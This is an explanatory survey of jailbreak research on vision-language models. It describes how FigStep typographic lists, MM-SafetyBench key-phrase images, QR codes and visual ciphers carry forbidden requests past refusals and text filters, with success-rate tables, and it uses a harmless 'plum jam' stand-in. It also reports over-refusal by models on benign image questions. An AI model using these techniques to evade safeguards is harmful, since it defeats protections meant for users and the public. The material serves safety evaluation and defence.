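# Image-borne and text-based jailbreaks of vision-language models

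## Vision-language models, refusals and the two kinds of attack

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. A user can give it a photograph, a scanned page or a screenshot along with a typed question, and it answers in text. The GPT, Gemini and Claude families work this way, as do downloadable families such as Qwen and InternVL. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway.

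Attackers can use only text against a text-only model, but they can also use images against a vision-language model. In an image-borne attack, the picture can contain the forbidden request while the typed text looks harmless or incomplete. In a text-based transfer attack, the attacker types a jailbreak prompt made for text-only models into a vision-language model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *JailBreakV* that research on these models had mostly looked at image-borne attacks, and built a benchmark, JailBreakV-28K, to test both kinds.

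To keep the examples harmless, pretend that a recipe for plum jam is forbidden.

### How an image reaches the language model

A language model represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A vision-language model adds two parts that turn an image into vectors of the same kind. An image encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, usually a small neural network, then maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, called the language backbone, processes the mapped vectors together with the typed text and generates the answer.

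In the notation of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the encoder $f_V$ turns an image $x$ into $V = f_V(x) = [v_1, \ldots, v_N]$, the connector $P$ turns that into $\tilde{V} = P(V)$, and the backbone receives a single sequence

$$X = [\tilde{v}_1, \ldots, \tilde{v}_N, t_1, \ldots, t_M],$$

where $t_1, \ldots, t_M$ are the typed tokens. The encoder in that study takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into patches of 14 pixels. That makes a 24 by 24 grid, so 576 vectors stand ahead of the first typed word. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen 2.5 VL, where patch vectors enter the backbone's context on the same footing as word vectors. A typed "plum jam" and a photographed label that reads "plum jam" therefore both end up as runs of vectors in one sequence. They are not the same vectors, though, and a refusal that the typed words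 set off need not follow from the pictured ones.

Newer models keep the same three parts but refine how they connect. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 by 2 block of patch features into one visual token, and further connectors add features from inside the encoder directly to the first three layers of the backbone. The training order matters more here than these connections. Qwen's developers first trained the connector alone, with the encoder and backbone frozen, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion more tokens. Their data also included some 30 million in-house images for text recognition, so the model can read words in pictures because its developers trained it to. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal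 Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar order as the usual one, except that the later stage updates only the connector and the backbone.

Not all vision-language models are built by joining separately made parts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) calls that approach "late fusion" and contrasts it with "early fusion", in which developers train on images and text together from the start. It counts Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 among the early-fusion efforts. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, although the model still has a vision encoder that feeds visual tokens into the backbone's stream. The discussion of mismatched parts below applies most directly to late fusion.

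### How models learn to refuse

Pre-training leaves a language model with plenty of knowledge that its developer would rather it did not share. Refusal training teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge but does not delete it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui et al., 2024) describes the two usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the responses it should give, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran et al., 2023) pointed out that developers had mostly aimed such techniques at text-only models.

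A vision-language model connects a backbone of that kind to an image encoder. The encoder in Qwen 2.5 VL, for instance, began training with a CLIP-style objective, which rewards it for giving a picture and its caption similar vectors. That task doesn't involve refusing requests. The connector then learns from more pictures and text, and Luo and colleagues note that this training data typically contains no safety examples. So the backbone may have seen thousands of refusals of typed requests but none of requests shown in an image.

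A less obvious way to lose a refusal is through fine-tuning. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) cites the tendency of later fine-tuning to weaken safety behaviour that a model has already acquired. MiniGPT-4 is less exposed to this than LLaVA-1.5, because its training updated only the connector and left the backbone with the weights it had as a text model, while LLaVA-1.5's training also updated the backbone. If LLaVA-1.5 answers a pictured request for jam, the cause might be the unfamiliar image vectors or the retraining, and the answer alone does not show which. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) cites earlier findings that even a blank or irrelevant image can bring out a harmful response to a prompt that the model would refuse as text alone. *VLM-Guard* (2025) attributes such failures to a separation between image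 and text in the model's internal representations.

All this describes the models of 2023 and 2024 better than those of 2026. Ren and colleagues say that LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 only inherited their refusals from the backbone, whereas Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL also received some safety training after the vision encoder was attached. Current models vary widely. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on the same set of text and image jailbreaks. GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 2.17% of cases and GLM-4.6V in 78.38%. Vision-language models can evidently learn to refuse, at least against a fixed set of attacks like this one.

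### What counts as a success

Gong and colleagues define a jailbreak as a change of form. It turns a prohibited query $Q^*$ into another query $Q^{\text{jail}}$, and it works to the extent that the model becomes more likely to give a response that serves the original purpose:

$$\Pr[O(Q^*, M(Q^{\text{jail}})) = 1] > \Pr[O(Q^*, M(Q^*)) = 1].$$

Here $M$ is the model and $O$ is an ideal referee who decides whether a response fulfils the request. The referee compares the response with $Q^*$, the plain request for a jam recipe, not with the picture or story that carried it.

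Nobody has the ideal referee, so researchers use a judge, a person or a model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as that judge sees it:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i; P_i),$$

where $P_i$ is the $i$-th request, $R_i$ the response to its disguised version, and $J$ equals 1 if the judge finds a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 as judge; it scores each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 4 or a 5 counts as a success.

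Some studies instead count every response that is not a refusal as a success. Ren and colleagues object to this. They sort responses into refusals, harmful answers, and responses that neither refuse nor do what the prompt asks. Given requests shown as images of text, Llama 3.2 Vision refused at least in part 12% of the time, gave a harmful answer 4% of the time, and did neither in the remaining 84%. The attack's success rate is therefore 88% if every response except a refusal counts, but 4% if only harmful answers count.

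Misunderstanding is a particular nuisance in the image channel, where the model has to read the request before it can refuse it. Wang and colleagues therefore report a conditional rate as well, which drops the cases that the model failed to understand:

$$\text{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}.$$

Suppose a model receives 100 photographed requests for jam, which it is meant to refuse. It misreads 20 and answers 40 of the other 80. Its attack success rate is 40%, and its conditional rate, which counts only the requests it read correctly, is 50%. The attack success rate measures how exposed the product is today. The conditional rate is a better guide to how the model behaves when it can read the request, and presumably to how a later version that reads better will behave.

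Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both give way half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It still scores one at 60% and the other at 46%, because it errs in different directions. The authors warn that the same can happen between two attack methods on one system. A comparison of typed with pictured requests is open to exactly this, and using the same judge for both does not cure it.

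The number of attempts the attacker gets matters at least as much. Under best-of-k scoring, a request counts as broken if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that provides the jam recipe in 1% of attempts will therefore provide it at least once in 392 attempts with probability 0.98. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, criticized by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one method had 392 sampled responses per request and its rival had one. They also gave an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, a set of requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high-randomness setting, and found that 83% of the requests counted as broken.

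Studies of vision-language models differ widely in how many attempts they allow per request, so their attack success rates are not directly comparable. Gong and colleagues scored the best of five responses, with people reading the responses. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) allowed 7,200 attempts per request. Wang and colleagues collected one response per test case.

The opposite failure is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. A model that turned down every message with a picture attached would have a perfect score against image-borne attacks and would be useless to anyone with a photograph of a plum tree. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave models identical images and questions under ordinary and under safety-minded instructions, and found that under the latter the models often declined questions they could answer correctly. Ren and colleagues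 saw Llama 3.2 Vision refuse merely to say what words an image contained, on the ground that it could not provide someone's identity. (The image did hold part of a forbidden request, so some caution was defensible, but it showed no person.)

### Six ways to ask for jam

The same request can reach a model in at least six ways.

| Delivery | Text channel | Image channel |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The request for the recipe, plain or inside a jailbreak prompt | Nothing |
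| Text with an irrelevant image | The same words | A blank square, or a photograph of a bicycle |
| Words in the image | A neutral instruction that refers to the image | The request in writing |
| Picture of the subject | A neutral question about what the image shows | Plums simmering in a pan |
| Code to decode | A neutral instruction to work out the content | The request in encoded form |
| Split content | The action, without its object | The object, without the action |

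Ordinary language-model jailbreaks belong in the first row. When used against a vision-language model, they either stay there or move to the second row, which includes most of JailBreakV-28K. Luo and colleagues paired each of 5,000 text jailbreaks with four images: one blank, one of random noise, one natural photograph and one synthetic image. The synthetic images do not quite fit the second row because they were generated from keywords in the prompt.

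Gong and colleagues' FigStep attack uses typographic images, which are pictures of written words. MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 5,040 text-image pairs, uses query-relevant images, which depict or spell out the key phrase of a request. These images can fall under "picture of the subject", "words in the image" or "split content", depending on how much the typed text reveals. Ren and colleagues classify the benchmark as split content and also describe a subtler variety, in which the picture and text are each harmless alone but harmful together. Encoded images include QR codes and visual ciphers; *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compares a visual cipher with a typed counterpart.

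In optimised pixel perturbation attacks, a computer search adjusts the pixels of an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model's behaviour changes. The search generally needs access to the inner workings of the model or its encoder. The resulting image contains no request that a person could read, and in the simplest version the forbidden request is typed as ordinary text. These attacks do not belong on the list because they provide little evidence about whether a model treats a request written in an image differently from a typed one.

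In the table where Gong and colleagues compare FigStep with other methods, "QR" stands for query-relevant images, the kind used in MM-SafetyBench, not QR codes. The success rates of 22% to 38% in that row are therefore not evidence on QR codes. "Query-relevant" in the attack list of JailBreakV-28K also refers to MM-SafetyBench-style images.

The cleanest way to test whether the channel itself affects an attack's success is to deliver the same request with the same trick, once as text and once as an image. Wang and colleagues ran such matched pairs and found that putting the instruction in an image did not consistently raise the success rate, which casts doubt on the idea that images are simply the weak point. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), which implements about 13 multimodal attacks and a range of defences, reports that resistance to different types of attack varies significantly with modality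 and architecture. A defence that stops a typed request may not stop the same request in an image, so its developer may need to test the two separately.

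## Harmful requests written or pictured in an image

Much of the later work on image-borne attacks builds on two papers from November 2023. FigStep writes the whole request in an image. MM-SafetyBench moves only the key phrase into the image and leaves the rest of the question in the text prompt. Both papers tested models that are now very old, so their success rates are only of historical interest. Their experiments that changed one part of the attack at a time are more useful today.

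### How FigStep works

An attacker who wants the plum jam recipe rewrites the question as a list heading, such as "Steps to make plum jam", adds empty items beneath it, and turns the list into a typographic image. The accompanying text prompt asks the model to complete the list and never mentions jam. This prompt is the same for every request, so anyone who monitored only the text would see the same bland instruction whatever the list was about.

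Gong and colleagues had three reasons to expect FigStep to work. Vision-language models learn to read text in images, so they should be able to follow instructions there. Refusal training might not carry over from typed requests to pictured ones. And a model may be more likely to comply when asked to continue a list than when asked to answer a question. The third reason doesn't depend on images, since an attacker could also type an unfinished list, so a high score for FigStep does not by itself show that using an image made the model more likely to comply.

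The attack requires only a single message and no access to the model's weights, so Gong and colleagues recommended it as a more convenient baseline for safety testing than pixel perturbations.

### What FigStep scored in 2023

The test questions came from SafeBench, a set of 500 that Gong and colleagues built. They described ten topics prohibited by the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, had GPT-4 generate 50 questions on each, and checked the results by hand. Seven of the topics are plainly about harm: illegal activities, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy. The other three are legal, financial and health advice, where the policies prohibited tailored advice that no qualified person has reviewed. A later benchmark, also called *SafeBench* (2024), is a separate project with its own questions.

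The researchers tested the questions on six open models, first as plain text and then as FigStep images. The FigStep scores are best-of-five, as judged by people.

| Model | Language backbone | Plain typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Vicuna 1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
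| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The 44.8% is the success rate of questions asked without any jailbreak, so the gap of almost 38 points compares FigStep with no jailbreak, not with text jailbreaks. Gong and colleagues also tested FigStep against five text jailbreaks on one model, and it outperformed all of them.

The average also hides some odd cases. CogVLM scored 8.2% on plain questions mostly because it failed to understand typed questions that came without an image, rather than because it behaved well. It often replied that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for plain questions and 81.6% for FigStep, and the gap shrinks to about 30 points. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B shows almost no gap because it answered most of the plain questions too. With Vicuna 7B, MiniGPT-4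 misunderstood many of the FigStep images, which kept its FigStep score down to 68%.

MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 is the most informative case because Llama 2 had received serious refusal training. On the seven topics about harm, the model gave prohibited answers to 5.14% of plain questions and 76.86% of FigStep images. On legal, financial and health advice, it did so for 67.33% of plain questions and 96% of FigStep images. Its overall rate of 23.8% on plain questions therefore comes mainly from topics it had barely learned to refuse, and FigStep has a larger effect on the topics it had learned to refuse than the overall averages suggest.

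The scoring rule favored the attacker, but the attack often succeeded even with few attempts. On a subset of 50 questions, a single attempt succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 13B and up to 60% on CogVLM and on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2. With three attempts, the success rate exceeded 80% on all of these models.

Gong and colleagues also tried an AI judge on the same subset. It gave FigStep 72% on LLaVA, 72% on MiniGPT-4 and 64% on CogVLM, compared with 92%, 90% and 82% from human reviewers. It also scored the plain questions lower, so FigStep still scored far higher than they did. In one case, the model outlined how to draft a contract. The human reviewers counted this as a policy violation because nobody qualified had checked it, but the AI judge did not. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different standards for harm, not just mistakes.

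### What the image adds

The best evidence on the image's role comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes parts of the attack to see which ones matter. Gong and colleagues delivered 50 questions, five from each topic, in six ways to LLaVA-1.5 13B, MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, and CogVLM. People again judged the responses.

| Typed text | Image | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
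| Plain question | None | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Unfinished list | None | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Unfinished list and instruction to complete it | None | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| None | Unfinished list | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Instruction to answer the question shown | Plain question | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Instruction to complete the list (FigStep) | Unfinished list | 92% | 90% | 82% |

FigStep and the fully typed list contain the same information, and their instructions differ only by a word or two telling the model where to look. Moving the list into an image raised the success rate from 60% to 92% on LLaVA and from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT-4. With 50 questions, those increases are from 30 successes to 46 and from 15 to 45, which are too large to attribute to chance.

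Yet an image is no use to the attacker if it contains the wrong thing. When the plain question moved from text to image, LLaVA's rate fell from 32% to zero and MiniGPT-4's rose only from 18% to 26%. The benefit of the image therefore depends on the list. One way to put a number on that is to subtract the effect of the image on a plain question from its effect on an unfinished list:

$$\text{LLaVA: } (92-60)-(0-32)=64$$

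$$\text{MiniGPT-4: } (90-30)-(26-18)=52$$

Most of FigStep's effectiveness on these models comes from combining the image with the list framing. If the effects of the two were simply additive, both results would be zero.

The typed instruction is also necessary. When Gong and colleagues sent only the picture of the list, LLaVA gave a prohibited answer 4% of the time. They concluded that the picture alone did not make the user's request clear. This seems right, since a user might send a heading and some empty items to have them described, transcribed or completed.

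It is less clear why the pictured question did so badly. Gong and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to refuse an instruction to answer a question directly than an instruction to continue a list. But LLaVA may have scored zero either because it recognised the 50 questions as forbidden or because it had trouble with the task.

The results call for caution for two other reasons. CogVLM shows the biggest jump, from 0% to 82%, but this has little to do with refusals because the model handled typed questions so poorly. The typed questions also came with no image. Attaching a blank one would have separated the effect of writing the request in an image from the effect of including any image at all. The lack of this control probably matters little, since a blank image raised the average success rate by only 2.19 points when Wang and colleagues tested newer models in 2026. But they did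 not test LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4.

A further test, scored by the AI judge, varied the look of the writing and the wording of the typed instruction. Rewording the instruction changed the success rate by at most 12 points. Handwriting made a much bigger difference for some models, cutting the rate on MiniGPT-4 from 72% to 22% but on LLaVA only from 72% to 64%. Gong and colleagues link this to how well each model reads. If they are right, a low success rate with a typographic image can be a sign that the model reads the text in it poorly.

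Neither the image nor the list framing was enough by itself, at least on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Pictured prompts do not always work better than typed ones. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts in both forms, and the typed form worked better on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

FigStep has become less effective against the strongest models. In 2023, GPT-4V already resisted it better than the open models did, although variants that spread the words over several images succeeded more often on GPT-4V. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) used a different set of requests and reported that FigStep succeeded 0.6% of the time on GPT-5 and 24.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

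### Moving only the key phrase

The query-relevant images of *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) came from the observation that LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to answer a forbidden request when it was also shown a photograph of the request's subject. The paper tested the model on 300 typed requests, each paired with one relevant photograph and one chosen at random. With the random photographs, attacks succeeded about 5.1% of the time for illegal activities and 2.3% for hate speech. The rates were much higher with the relevant photographs, for the same typed requests. In our example, LLaVA would refuse to explain how to make plum jam when shown a bicycle, but might well explain it when shown a jar.

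To build the benchmark, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions for 13 scenarios. They threw out repeats, along with any question to which GPT-4 gave a precise answer. GPT-4 then picked out the key phrase of each remaining question, the words that decide whether it is safe. For a question about how to make plum jam, that is "plum jam". The researchers turned each phrase into three images:

- a picture of the subject, which they made with the image generator Stable Diffusion;
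- a typographic image of the phrase;
- a combined image, with the picture above and the phrase below.

Finally, GPT-4 rewrote the question to remove the phrase. For example, the typed text might ask for the steps to make the product in the image. The full benchmark has 1,680 questions, each with three images, and a small version has 168 questions.

The rewriting makes the benchmark a different test from the photograph experiment, where the typed request was complete without the image. In the benchmark, the model has to read "plum jam" from the image to identify what it is being asked to make. A query-relevant image in MM-SafetyBench can therefore affect the result in two ways, by weakening the refusal or by failing to convey the request.

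The rewriting does not always make the typed text innocent, either. If the request is for a way to make plum jam without the neighbours noticing, "plum jam" moves into the image, but the typed text is still a request for a way to make the product without the neighbours noticing, which would worry a careful reader. *VLSBench* (2024) criticised multimodal safety benchmarks in general because their typed questions often reveal the risky content of the image. A model can then do well by detecting risk in the text, without having learned anything about images.

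### What MM-SafetyBench found

Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models, including LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, CogVLM, InstructBLIP, IDEFICS and Qwen-VL. GPT-4 judged the responses, and in a comparison it did about as well as three engineers. For eight scenarios, such as fraud and malware, an answer was unsafe if it contained harmful content. To count as safe, the model had to decline in the two political scenarios, and in law, finance and health it had to state that it was not qualified.

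Those last five scenarios inflate the averages. LLaVA-1.5 7B failed them between 79% and 95% of the time on typed questions alone, so an attack could raise the failure rate little further. The table below gives the published averages over all 13 scenarios, then the averages over only the eight about harmful content, calculated from the published results for each scenario.

| Model | Scenarios | Typed question, no image | Generated picture | Written phrase | Both |
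|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | All 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| | Eight harmful | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | All 13 | 44.6% | 45.2% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| | Eight harmful | 15.6% | 16.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | All 13 | 36.1% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| | Eight harmful | 0.7% | 6.5% | 17.3% | 17.9% |

On the eight harmful scenarios, the written phrase raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 7B by about 44 percentage points, while the generated picture raised it by about 5. Combining the two added less than a point over the phrase alone. The phrase's effect varied by scenario. It raised the success rate from 5.25% to 79.38% for illegal activities, but only from 3.03% to 14.75% for economic harm.

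Liu and colleagues suggest that writing works better because it corresponds directly to the forbidden question. Put more simply, their explanation is that writing is harder to misunderstand. A label that reads "plum jam" identifies the product, whereas a picture of plums in a pan could show jam, chutney or compote. Some subjects are also hard to depict. In the malware scenario, the generated picture *lowered* the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 13B from 32.14% to 11.36%, perhaps because the model could not tell what the user wanted.

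MiniGPT-4's lower scores do not make it the safer model. Liu and colleagues give an example in which it described the image when it should have refused the question. They found the same problem in other models, some of which misread the image while others gave answers unrelated to the question. They therefore counted refusals as well as harmful answers. LLaVA-1.5 rarely refused and was easy to attack, while IDEFICS avoided harmful answers by producing irrelevant text. None of the 12 models combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

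Gong and colleagues, who invented FigStep, found that it succeeded more often than query-relevant images on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2. They used 150 questions that had never succeeded when typed plainly. FigStep succeeded on 82% of the questions about illegal activities, compared with 38% for query-relevant images. The rates were 38% and 22% for hate speech, and 86% and 38% for malware. FigStep puts the entire instruction in the image, which may explain the difference, but the two attacks also use different typed text.

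Newer models do much better on these tests. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) introduced a successor, MM-SafetyBench++, which includes safe requests as well as unsafe ones. In one of the benchmark's attack modes, GPT-5 refused nearly all the unsafe requests and still answered the safe ones well. LLaVA-1.5 7B still missed most of the unsafe requests. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model of similar size, came close to the smaller proprietary models, so the improvement extends beyond the largest systems.

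### Why a relevant picture might matter

Liu and colleagues suggest that a relevant photograph activates the parts of the model that connect vision to language, which were trained on data without safety examples, whereas with an irrelevant one the backbone dominates and its refusal training takes effect. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not look inside the model to check it. The small effect of the generated pictures in the benchmark is only weak evidence against it, since those pictures also had to stand in for missing words.

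The experiments by Wang and colleagues are more informative because they varied the picture while keeping the underlying request the same. The average success rate was 34.77% with no image. Blank images, random noise and nature photographs added between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, and task-relevant pictures added between 8.5 and 13. This supports, on much newer models, the original observation that a picture's content matters far more than its presence.

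The ranking of the pictures fits the 2023 hypothesis less well. Images of a dangerous context, which are the closest to Liu and colleagues' photographs, had the smallest effect of the five relevant types, at 8.45 points. Identity credentials added 10.47 points and authorisation documents 12.96. Wang and colleagues suggest that such documents make a request look legitimate. If so, part of the effect may depend little on vision, since an attacker could also claim authorisation in typed text. Their image conditions do not include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on presenting the document as a picture.

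## QR codes and other images the model has to decode

A typographic image of a request shows its words. A QR code, the square machine-readable barcode, can contain the same request, but people can't read it by eye. The model has to decode the pattern into words before it can recognize the request and refuse it. This complicates safety testing, because a model that can't decode the image won't answer the request, even if it would answer the same request in plain text.

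### Reading and decoding

Strong models now read printed text in images almost as well as typed text. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 92.33% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, when the exam was typed and 90.93% when it was an image. Smaller models are less consistent. InternVL3-8B scored 59.83% on the typed exam, 33.93% when everything was in the image, and 69.09% when only the instructions were typed. In *ReadBench* (2025), all the models did much worse when the text in the images ran to several pages.

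Models fail to read text in an image when it is too small. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested seven models on printed strings of characters, not QR codes. When the text was less than half the size a model needed, no model read a single string correctly, though they rarely reported success.

The model has to decode a QR code by calculation, because nothing in the pattern looks like a letter and there is no key for looking up each symbol, as there is with a symbol cipher.

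### How a QR code stores text

A QR code is a grid of black and white squares called modules, each of which stands for one bit. The smallest standard version has 21 modules per side, or 441 in all (Yoda, Kawamoto and Kera, 2025, *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*). Some modules form fixed patterns that help a camera find the code. Most of the others hold data in groups of eight bits, called codewords, which run up and down the grid in a zigzag. In the usual mode for ordinary text, each English letter or space takes eight bits, so "plum jam" fills 64 modules, plus a few for information such as the text's length.

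QR codes also contain spare codewords, which let a decoder repair damage. The method is Reed–Solomon coding, and it comes in four strengths. If a code has $M_{\text{ecc}}$ error-correction codewords, the decoder can repair up to

$$t = \lfloor M_{\text{ecc}}/2 \rfloor$$

damaged ones. With ten error-correction codewords, for example, it can repair any five.

Finally, the encoding software flips some of the modules according to one of eight mask patterns, to avoid long runs of a single colour. The words "plum jam" therefore look different under each mask. To recover them, a decoder has to locate the grid, identify the mask, undo it, collect the bits in the right order and repair any errors. Having learned the shape of the printed word "plum" does not help a model read the code.

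### Can a model do this unaided?

No published work appears to measure how well current vision-language models decode QR codes from pixels alone. The closest evidence suggests they would do badly.

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells and asked them to copy out which cells were filled. The instructions prohibited code and image-processing tools. Each grid came as two images, one of black and white squares and one of printed characters, so both versions went through the image encoder. The models' F1 scores were between 63% and 84% on the printed characters and between 29% and 39% on the squares. F1 combines the share of filled cells that the model found with the share of its claimed cells that were filled.

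The models classified 66% to 73% of the squares correctly. A completely blank answer would have scored about 73%, because on average about 60 of the 225 squares were filled.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for a QR code. Suppose a model reads each module correctly 73% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all eight bits of a codeword right is

$$0.73^8 \approx 0.08,$$

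so about 92% of the codewords would contain an error. Reed–Solomon coding can never repair as many as half of them. Even 91% accuracy, the best that any model managed on the printed characters, would leave about 53% of the codewords damaged. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which would spare some codewords, but the shortfall on squares is too large for that to make much difference.

Levental's experiment was small, with one reported trial per condition, and copying a grid aloud is a different task from decoding it. The models tested have also been superseded, but newer ones still have trouble with careful visual scanning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%.

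A neural network can learn to decode QR codes. Yoda and colleagues trained one on 500,000 examples containing website names, and it decoded an average of more than 93% of new codes in the three smallest QR code versions. It could recover some codes too damaged for pyzbar, an ordinary decoding program, apparently because it had learned which strings of letters are likely. This also caused mistakes, such as turning the made-up word "freedoz" into "freedom".

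This does not show that a chatbot could do the same. The network received the modules as a string of bits, so it never had to find them in a picture, and the researchers used a single mask for each dataset. When the masks varied, as they do in practice, the average success rate across masks fell to 68.3%.

### Decoding with a tool

Many models can now avoid the problem by running code. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* describes giving the model Code Interpreter so it can zoom in on, crop or inspect an image before answering. A model with a similar tool could presumably run an ordinary QR decoder if one was installed.

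The decoder's output is text. In *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that use tools, the system adds the tools' outputs to the dialogue for use in later steps. If a tool of this kind decodes a QR code containing the jam request, the language backbone receives the request as ordinary words. Its training on typed requests may then help it refuse, and a text filter can also check the words. But the filter has to cover tool outputs, because the user's message may be only a polite request to open the attached code.

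A request encoded in a QR code can reach the backbone through the image channel or the text channel. If the model decodes the pixels itself, the request stays in the image channel and bypasses any text filter on the input. If a tool decodes the QR code, the request arrives in the text channel. A test that reports one success rate for "QR codes" without recording which of these happened would be hard to interpret.

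### The missing QR code studies

There seem to be no published measurements of how often QR codes succeed in carrying forbidden requests past a vision-language model. The same goes for injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker plants in material that a model processes for somebody else. Someone may have run such a test without publishing it, but there is currently no attack success rate to cite. (The "QR" figures in jailbreak papers are for query-relevant images.)

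Security research on QR codes is mostly about attacks that deceive people. In "quishing", or QR phishing, an attacker gets someone to scan a code that leads to a fraudulent website. This works because people cannot tell what a code contains before they scan it. *Detecting Quishing Attacks with Machine Learning Techniques Through QR Code Analysis* (2025) tries to identify malicious codes from their visual structure without opening the content. *ALFA* (2026) addresses the same problem for decorative codes, whose modules blend into a picture. A detector trained on phishing links would not necessarily flag a code that contains a request to a chatbot, such as one for a jam recipe, and neither paper measures whether a chatbot would comply.

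### The same trick as text and as an image

The closest controlled evidence on decoding comes from *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, which Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They sent 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to six models using four visual tricks, each of which had a text counterpart.

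One attack used a visual cipher. The model received one image with a key that matched symbols to words, another with the request written in those symbols, and typed instructions to decode the request and carry it out. The text-only version used invented words instead of symbols, with both the key and the encoded request typed. Both versions divided the request into words the same way and used the same prompting strategy.

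This cipher is easier to decode than a QR code because the key contains ordinary printed words, which models read well, and the model only has to match each symbol to its entry. But the cipher stays in the image channel throughout, so it directly tests whether models refuse a request they have decoded from an image.

Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each classified every response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The researchers used the majority label, or the label least favourable to the attack when there was no clear majority. They counted a request as broken if any of five attempts produced full compliance. Two of the judges were also among the models under test, which is not ideal, although all three judges agreed on 84.3% of the responses.

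| Model | Textual cipher | Visual cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% |

The difference between the two ciphers was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, a result the paper's abstract highlights. Haiku complied with 65 of the 159 requests under the visual cipher and 17 under the textual cipher. Most of the other differences were tiny. With the visual cipher, GPT-5.2 complied with four more requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one fewer. Averaged over all six models, the visual cipher's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than the textual cipher's. Without Haiku, the difference was 2.4 points.

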